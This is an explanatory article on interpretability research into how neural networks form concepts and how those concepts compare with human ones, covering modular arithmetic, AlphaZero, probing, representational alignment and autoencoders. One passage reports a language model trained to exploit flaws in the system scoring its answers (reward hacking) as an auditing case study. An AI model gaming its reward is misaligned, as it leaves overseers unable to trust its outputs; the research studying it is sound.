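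McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of a single, more abstract method. It resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each unit narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles, and the right answer is in all the groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli.

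*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that does modular sums with images instead of symbols also groks and combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

All this comes from one task, which researchers chose because they could analyse it completely. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks doing this kind of arithmetic. Barez and colleagues note that grokking also occurs outside such tasks, but nobody has traced a concept forming in a large model in as much detail.

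### Was the concept already in the random weights?

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for the view that training only amplifies what is already there. They trained a network with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23, a task with 11 possible frequencies. Each unit's weights start as a random mixture of all 11, and during training the frequencies compete within each unit until only one is left. He, Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the winner is the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

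This fits Fodor's picture, in which every candidate is present from the start and training selects one, only in a weak sense. Any list of 23 numbers, including 23 house prices, is a mixture of those 11 frequencies and a constant. Training produces units that each keep to one frequency, with output weights that match their input weights, so that the units' individual errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs. The untrained network lacks this arrangement. Its random starting weights influence which frequency each unit ends up with, but they don't contain a method of adding.

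### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights and without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network across a million training steps.

The researchers took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. For each concept, they trained simple probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main layers, at many checkpoints. Each probe could use only a small part of a layer's 16,384 numbers, which made it harder for the probe to work out the concept by itself.

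One of the experiment's two controls was to train the probes on the raw board position. If a probe can find a concept there, such as the number of pieces, then finding it in the network is not evidence of what the network has learned. The other control was the usual check of replacing the concept with random numbers. Later checkpoints can also be compared with the earliest ones, when the network was still close to its random start.

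The probes could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's overall score for a position from the early checkpoints. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, they explained more than 75% of the variation in the score by the tenth layer. Many other concepts started to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. But the probes never found some concepts, many of which involve pawns.

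McGrath and colleagues only probed for these concepts, so they did not show that AlphaZero uses them. They point out that intervening is difficult because chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

Some of the probes' mistakes suggest that AlphaZero's concepts differ from the human-made ones. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures like this because a separate search deals with them, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for them itself. The probe therefore found something close to Stockfish's score, but with a little looking ahead built in.

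The results suggest that at least some chess concepts come from the game and not just from human tradition, since a network that never saw a human game learned similar ones. They can't show what else AlphaZero learned, because the researchers chose in advance which concepts to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, reports that its games have features that human games lack.

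### Categories that come with human text

Language models train on human text, so they can pick up human categories from how people use words. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features in the language model Pythia by matching them across checkpoints saved throughout its training. Early in training, many features responded to particular tokens (words or parts of words). By 286 billion tokens of training, features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs (like "arrival"), had emerged and grown stronger. The features kept changing even after accuracy had stopped improving.

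These features are new to the model in the ordinary sense, because its random starting weights had nothing like them. But the people who wrote the training text already followed the rules for such nouns, even if few could have stated them. Pythia therefore shows that training can form a concept without anyone labelling examples of it. It provides much less evidence than AlphaZero does about which concepts a network would form without human guidance.

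### New meanings within one prompt

A language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops of learning. The outer loop, ordinary training, adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the model adapts its activations to the task at hand as it reads a prompt. If the inner loop can produce new concepts, even a network with frozen weights can acquire them.

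Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this with familiar words in unfamiliar roles. They placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only a long list of words, produced by stepping at random from each word to one of its neighbours on the grid, and had to predict a possible next word. As the list grew, the model's average activations for the 16 words came to form a grid. In another test, with words on a ring, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one, matching the words' assigned positions.

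New meanings didn't always replace old ones. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order, the usual circle remained the dominant pattern, and the new ring appeared in weaker directions. The model still learned to predict the next day in the new order.

Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to reflect new meanings, and that this let it do the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Some parts of a language model, called induction heads, follow the rule "if B came after A before, predict B when A appears again". On a random walk this rule always gives a valid answer, because each word is followed by one of its neighbours. Other parts, called previous-token heads, copy information about each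 word into the activation for the word after it. In this task they mix every word with its neighbours, which could produce the grid by itself. When the researchers took 16 random lists of numbers and mixed each with its neighbours' lists once, a clear grid appeared.

They also tested the explanation on Llama. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40%, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%. Yet the grid remained with the induction heads off, so it isn't enough for the model to do the task, and may be a by-product. The explanation leaves open why the grid takes so long to appear, even though previous-token heads work from the first words of the prompt.

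The evidence for new concepts is weakest when the model has to use the grid for another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk, followed by examples of a simple rule such as "go two steps down", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. Four models with public weights mostly did badly, although their activations had come to reflect the grid. On the 4 × 4 grid, they scored about 40% on the one-step and two-step rules. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's position, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

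Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These were versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. They did better when the words were in a line, but failed almost completely on grids. Both model families date from 2025, and newer models may do better. In the models tested, the grid looks more like a trace of the text they have processed than a concept they can use to reason.

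### Do networks use placeholder symbols?

The 113 symbols in Nanda and colleagues' experiment start out with no meaning, like the count list that children memorise in Carey's account. The network gives each symbol a place on its circles based only on how it combines with the others. This resembles the first half of bootstrapping. The network can work out that 3 + 4 = 7, but the second half is missing because it has nothing else to match the symbols with, such as groups of seven objects for the symbol 7.

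A network with both symbols and pictures comes closer. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that represents each category by a list of 20 numbers. The list for "apple" sets up the rest of the network to judge whether a picture shows an apple. The network normally learns these lists along with its weights. After training on 1,000 categories, it judged new pictures with 86% to 100% accuracy, depending on the category, compared with 50% for guessing.

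As a control, the researchers gave each category a random list that training could not change. Such a list is an arbitrary symbol that can come to stand for apples only if the rest of the network learns how to use it. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, only about two percentage points lower than with learned lists. In a smaller version of the network, however, accuracy was 79.3% with random lists and 95.4% with learned ones. A network can therefore give meaning to arbitrary symbols, but doing so uses capacity that it may not have.

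Guo and colleagues also passed concepts from one network to another. A "student" network learned 99 categories, and a "teacher" learned the same 99 plus one more. They trained a third network to translate the teacher's lists into the student's, then used it to give the student the list for the extra category. The student's weights did not change, but it could now judge whether pictures belonged to the new category with an average accuracy of 73% across 100 student-teacher pairs.

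This only partly resembles bootstrapping. The researchers supplied the translation, whereas Carey's children must notice for themselves that the count list matches the sizes of sets. The teacher had also worked out the meaning of the networks' list in advance, and the networks relied on a pretrained image network and human labels for the pictures. None of these experiments shows a network lining up two structures that it had built separately and extending the match to new cases, the step that Carey thinks gives children the concept SEVEN.

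### What a network starts with

The training examples alone can't explain what a network learns. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 3,830 of 12,769 sums. The other 8,939 sums each have 113 possible answers, so there are 113 to the power of 8,939 ways to fill them in, all of which fit the training examples equally well. Choosing one takes 8,939 × log₂ 113 ≈ 61,000 bits of information, more than twice the roughly 26,000 bits in the examples, so something built in has to favour the right answers.

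Rey's child, who had to settle on KANGAROO instead of KANGADILE, faced the same problem. For the network, a large part of the solution is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. A memorised list of answers needs larger weights than a circuit that adds, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the adding circuit. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never got beyond memorising. Barez and colleagues report that explaining this as a competition between two circuits also led to the correct prediction that networks can go back to memorising after they have generalised.

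A preference for small weights is innate in the network, but it isn't a concept and isn't specific to circles. This supports Carey's answer to Rey, that a learning mechanism can have built-in limits without representing the alternatives it rules out.

Designers can build in much more. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that units that compute sine waves suit this task and let a network learn it from fewer examples. In that case, part of the solution is innate. AlphaZero's input also has a separate map of the board for each type of piece, and its layers combine information from neighbouring squares. It doesn't have to discover KNIGHT or PAWN from pictures, but its design doesn't specify what a fork is.

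A network learns within a prompt using abilities and categories that are themselves the result of training. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reports that whether a network learns from examples in its prompt depends on the statistics of its training data. Training data helps if its items come in bursts, are highly varied, and include a few that are far more common than the rest, as with words in ordinary text. When the ability develops, it does so abruptly, together with an induction head. Human writing therefore shapes both how language models learn from a prompt and which categories they start with.

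A defender of Fodor could say that the prompt only selects among abilities the model gained in training, and that training only selects among functions the architecture allowed. Both claims are true, but they only move the question of where the concepts came from to an earlier stage. For the small transformer, the earliest stage consists of an architecture, a random set of weights and a rule for changing them, and nobody has found a method for addition in any of the three.

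## How closely do models' concepts match human ones?

The concepts a network learns in training may differ from the ones people use. For instance, AlphaZero's version of Stockfish's score included a little lookahead. Comparing a network's concepts with a person's is difficult because we don't have a list of either. Most researchers therefore compare which things each treats as similar, which is easier to observe. Someone with the concept FOOD, for example, should usually find a tomato more similar to a glass of milk than to a table.

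### Turning similarities into a score

The usual test is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether two objects go together can depend on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

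Researchers can work out a network's choices from its activations. Suppose a network has only three numbers for each object, which roughly track food, drink and furniture:

tomato = (2, 0, 0), milk = (2, 2, 0), wine = (1, 3, 0), table = (0, 0, 3)

The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers at each position. Tomato and milk score 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and the table scores 0 with both, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine score 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 8, while the tomato scores 4 with milk and 2 with wine, so the tomato is the odd one out. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* defines a network's odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one, so guessing would score one third.

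The similarities of all the pairs form a similarity matrix, which researchers can correlate with a matrix from people or another network. A less demanding test is whether each item has the same nearest neighbour in both matrices. In the example, the tomato's nearest neighbour is milk, and milk and wine are nearest to each other. Another network could have the same nearest neighbours but different similarities, such as 5 for tomato and milk, 4 for tomato and wine, and 6 for milk and wine.

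These methods ignore how a network encodes information. Reordering the network's numbers or reversing all their signs would leave every similarity unchanged. But the methods reveal little about the reasons behind a choice. A network that registered only whether a thing is wet inside would also pick the table from the first triplet.

### Object concepts in language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the odd-one-out task. Their 1,854 everyday objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, of which they sampled about 4.7 million to match an existing set of human judgements. They gave Gemini pictures of the objects and ChatGPT written descriptions. For each model, they then looked for a short list of numbers per object, as in the tomato example, that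 would predict the model's choices. They chose 66 numbers, or dimensions, because earlier work had found 66 for people.

Many dimensions were easy to label, and people and both models shared ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. The models' dimensions also sorted objects into 18 ordinary categories nearly as well as people's did. ChatGPT's were 83% correct, Gemini's 78% and people's 87%, while guessing would give about 10%. But only people had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, and only the models had ones for headwear, livestock and vegetables. These are all familiar concepts, which the models seem to have weighted differently than people did.

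Some of the missing human dimensions are visual. In a related study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on about 4,442 words and found that the models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or on movement, but not those that do (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*).

People don't always agree with each other about the odd one out, which limits how well anything can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the limit at about 68% on the same set of objects, and the language-model representations it tested fell short of that. Models may match people more easily on words than on pictures. *Cat, Rat, Meow* tested 32 language models on triplets of words and found that even small models' representations could agree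 with people as well as people agree with each other.

A model that matches people on one task may not match them on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that the similarities between concepts inferred from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in those inferred from people's choices. But the similarities inferred from people's responses stayed much the same whether they chose the odd one out, rated pairs or listed features, while GPT-3's changed with the task. This is evidence against GPT-3 having stable concepts. However, GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are several generations old, and newer models may be more consistent.

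The models learned from human text, so their human-like answers, like Pythia's grammatical features, are weak evidence about which concepts a learner would form without people's help.

### The same choice for different reasons

A model dimension and a human one can both be labeled "animal-related" and still differ. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million of the network's odd-one-out choices and compared them with 68 human dimensions. The model and human similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80.

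Mahner and colleagues first examined the network's dimensions with the usual interpretability tools. For example, they generated images designed to score as high as possible on a dimension, and these generally fitted the label people had given it. When they compared the network directly with people, they found mismatches. Some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's animal dimension, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. A dimension for string included thin, curvy things that weren't string.

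Human dimensions were mostly about what a thing is or what it is for, while the network's were more often about how it looks, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward looks. The bias was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The network and people often picked the same odd one out using different dimensions, as the network that tracked wetness would. An agreement score doesn't show this difference, which matters when somebody uses the network on pictures where different kinds of things look alike or things of the same kind look different.

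### Do models compress categories too much?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 language models share people's categories and their sense of which items are typical, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They clustered each model's activations for the items and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large scored 0.60, higher than some models a hundred times its size.

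The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the activation for "robin" is to the one for "bird", and compared this with how typical a bird people consider a robin to be. For most models the correlation was below 0.2.

They also argue that models compress their categories more than people do. Their score for a way of grouping items adds two costs:

score = bits that the group tells you about the item + average squared distance from the centre of the group

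Lower scores are better. Identifying one of eight items takes three bits. If you already know which group of four it is in, you need only two more, so knowing the group gives you one bit of information. With groups of two, knowing the group would give you two bits, but the members would usually lie closer together. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency where people keep richer distinctions.

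This comparison favors the models. Their clusters came from k-means, a standard method that works by reducing the second cost, and that cost was measured in the models' own activations. The human categories were not fitted to those activations, so they would probably have scored worse regardless of what human concepts are like.

The typicality result is more interesting, but it may also depend on the method. Du and colleagues compared two ways of getting a similarity matrix from Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both text and images. The matrix from its odd-one-out answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the human one, while the matrix from distances between its activations had a correlation of only 0.42. A model's answers may reflect that robins are typical birds even if its activations for "robin" and "bird" aren't close together.

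### Are capable models converging?

Researchers also compare networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and goals they were trained with. Its reasoning is that pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that predicts either one well has to represent that world. Some alignment researchers hope for something similar, under the name "natural abstractions".

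Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were neighbours in both. The overlap was larger for more capable language models but still small, at most about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Measures that compare whole similarity matrices rose with capability too. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise such scores. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two networks produce pure noise, with d independent numbers for each of n inputs. There is nothing for them to agree on, but their expected CKA is roughly

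d ÷ (d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.2 for networks with 256 numbers per input, 0.5 for 1,024 numbers and 0.8 for 4,096. Random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two sets of them have nearly the same matrix. The numbers in a real activation are not independent, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it still grows with the width of the network.

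Scores also tend to be inflated for deeper networks. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

The overlap between two networks' neighbours is much less sensitive to width. If each of 1,024 items has ten neighbours, two unrelated networks will share about 1% of them on average (10 ÷ 1,023), however wide the networks are.

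Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the pictures. They repeat the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set a threshold at the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is the raw score's margin above this threshold, divided by the largest possible margin. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

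Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

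Two replies appeared within months. One, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because the global measure, CKA, compares distances and the local one, neighbour overlap, doesn't. The team built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. They joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also rose with capability, but it fell when they required the lengths of the links to match.

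Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of those shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' measure is less global than it looks. They also question Gröger and colleagues' calibration. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85, but Shi and colleagues could predict the drop by looking at each model separately, so it is weak evidence of how well the models match each other. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA still rose with size. Whether models converge globally remains open, but all three groups agree that more capable models share more neighbours.

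None of this shows that people share the models' concepts, since these tests compare one network with another. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models could converge on a distinction that nobody can adequately describe. If models converge because of the structure of the world, we might expect people to converge with them, but people have different senses, much smaller memories and different tasks. Models may instead converge because of their training data, which people largely wrote and photographed, in which case the convergence is evidence about the data. Even if two systems agreed perfectly about which things are neighbours, such as robins and sparrows, they could still draw the boundary of BIRD in different places.

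### Do chess concepts fade in the deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim that a network's representations become less like human concepts from its first layers to its last. The network is an 18-layer transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes were correct up to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

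Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are useless. The best probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers "think like aliens".

The drop across layers has more ordinary explanations than the network replacing human concepts with alien ones. The main probes read the activation at a single position in the input, the one from which the network estimates how good a particular move is. In the last layers, that activation has to provide the estimate and may no longer need to contain the information used to compute it, just as a calculator's display shows a sum but not the numbers that were added.

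The information may also have moved or changed form. A probe can handle some changes in how a concept is encoded, because it is fitted to whichever direction works best, but it misses a concept that a layer stores at another position or in a form that no single direction captures. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe that reads every position, but it did worse than the simple ones even in classical chess, scoring 62% on knight outposts against 80% for a standard linear probe. The flexible probe could have matched the linear one by ignoring the extra positions, so its low score must come from the difficulty of training it on so few examples, and is little evidence of what the network contains.

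High accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret because these layers are close to the raw description of the board. Lomasov and colleagues don't report training their probes on the board itself, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero, or on an untrained network. They also don't report any interventions.

The Chess960 result is better evidence of a real limitation, because the network plays the variant much worse. It suggests that the network's concept of an outpost is tied to familiar positions, but that would still be a narrow version of a human concept. A failed probe shows only that one particular concept wasn't where researchers looked. To find a non-human concept, they would have to identify something in the deeper layers that drives the choice of moves and that they can't build from concepts players already have.

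### Looking for a concept that people lack

One proposal is to look for contradictions among the concepts people already have. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine somebody who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense without the concept DEPTH.

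Parisini and colleagues turned this into a test. It takes two known concepts and one unlabelled feature from a network, and measures how each pair is related. If the known concepts are opposed but both shrink as the feature grows, the three relations conflict, and the feature may stand for a concept missing from the list of known ones. In simulations of the polar example, the test gave higher scores for a round Earth than for a flat one, but only when it gave more weight to differences that matter for the network's task. The researchers knew in advance that the missing concept was depth. People can learn from such a conflict where to look for a concept, but not what it is or whether they could understand it.

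The best-known candidate for something networks share and people lack comes from older work on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a network. A change that fools one network often fools others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that really help to classify ordinary images but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse.

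In one experiment, researchers changed training images very slightly so that a network mistook each one for a different class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the images looked like clear photographs with the wrong labels. In one version, all the pictures of one class carried the name of the next, so a network that relied on the features people can see would misclassify ordinary photographs. A new network trained only on these images still classified 44% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the tiny changes, so these contained real information about the classes.

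Later work narrowed the claim. The same year, in a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about ordinary images, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness in networks that learn from images without labels. This suggests that these features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than concepts.

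People are slightly sensitive to these patterns too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. More often than chance, people chose the version altered to look like a cat to a network, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was small, and a slight bias in a forced choice isn't a concept people could reason with. But the result weakens the case that these patterns are entirely foreign to human vision.

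## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words?

Nearly everything researchers find inside language models is something they already have a name for, such as parts of speech, cities and sentiment. Pierucci and colleagues find this puzzling, because a network could organise information in a vast number of ways. They compare it to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we have seen no sign of alien life in a universe with so much room for it.

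Researchers surely find human concepts in language models partly because the models learn from human text. But the usual methods would give the same result even if models were full of unfamiliar concepts. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher who trains one for redness can only find redness or fail to find it. The same is true of methods that derive a direction from two contrasting sets of prompts, or from a description of a personality trait. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the published findings are not an unbiased census of what models represent. Probing has shown that models have many human concepts, but it provides almost no evidence about what share of their concepts are human.

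To estimate that share, researchers need methods that start from the activations instead of a list of concepts.

### Searching without labels

The most common method of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. It has a long list of features, usually many more than there are numbers in an activation, and each feature has its own direction d. For each activation h, the autoencoder gives every feature a strength f, which can't be negative, and adds up the results:

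h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for choosing strengths, to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As a result, most strengths are zero for any given activation.

The penalty matters because different sets of feature strengths can produce the same activation. Suppose activations have only two numbers, but the network uses three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two directions, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce it. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 2 and 1 produce the same activation, and so do 3, 3 and 2. The penalty favours 1, 1 and 0. That's the right answer if the network uses few features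 at a time, but the autoencoder is built on that assumption and can't test it.

An autoencoder needs no labels in advance, but researchers still have to work out what each feature means. They usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what those texts have in common. They also tend to judge an autoencoder by how many of its features they can describe, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so they can easily dismiss a feature they can't describe as a fault in the tool. This brings back the preference for human concepts when features are interpreted.

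Autoencoders also miss concepts that people understand well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a language model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model had learned about these flaws from a made-up academic paper. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected all the flaws. An autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that its training text rarely mentions.

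A feature may have little effect on a network's computation even when it matches something recognisable in the input. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with artificial languages in which this happened.

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, the proposed packing of unrelated concepts into the same units when a network has too few. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that superposition mostly doesn't happen. The best-known evidence for it was a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape found in both. If so, the unit stood for an unnamed concept that anybody can grasp once somebody points it out.

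Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of the units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. The audits seem to count a unit's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a similar project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of units, even by its most generous measure.

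This is the closest thing so far to a census, because it starts from the network's own parts. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight the auditors give to weak activity. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. His estimate and the auditors' percentages could both be right, since knowing what single units respond to is much less than knowing what a model computes with thousands of them together.

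### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. In May 2026 they published a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder works like this:

1. Researchers run a model on some text and record one activation, h, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
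2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is

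loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, from the error on each example. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to good reconstructions more likely. Without preparation it produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model.

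They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the mean gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructor's average error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

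These scores would mean little if the two copies had developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and "habit" to "house") in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

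The method can also find things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A probe would have found this only if somebody had already suspected it.

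But the descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. This makes it harder to find a non-human concept this way, because a baffling description might reflect an unfamiliar concept or simply be wrong.

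A score of 0.7 can also overstate how much of the model's state a person could learn from the description, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model and can recreate parts of an activation that the description leaves out. Suppose the model has a concept with no human name that activates whenever the model reads a certain kind of lease. If the description mentions such a lease, the same concept may also activate in the reconstructor. That raises the score, but a human reader learns only that the text was about a lease. The score measures how well words can put a copy of the model into the same state, which is easier than explaining that state to a person.

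### Which directions lead to words

In July 2026, another Anthropic team described a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each token and each layer, it gives the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later.

To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the final layer. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand prompts, over the positions where the change could occur, and over the positions where it could have an effect:

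J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ at or after t

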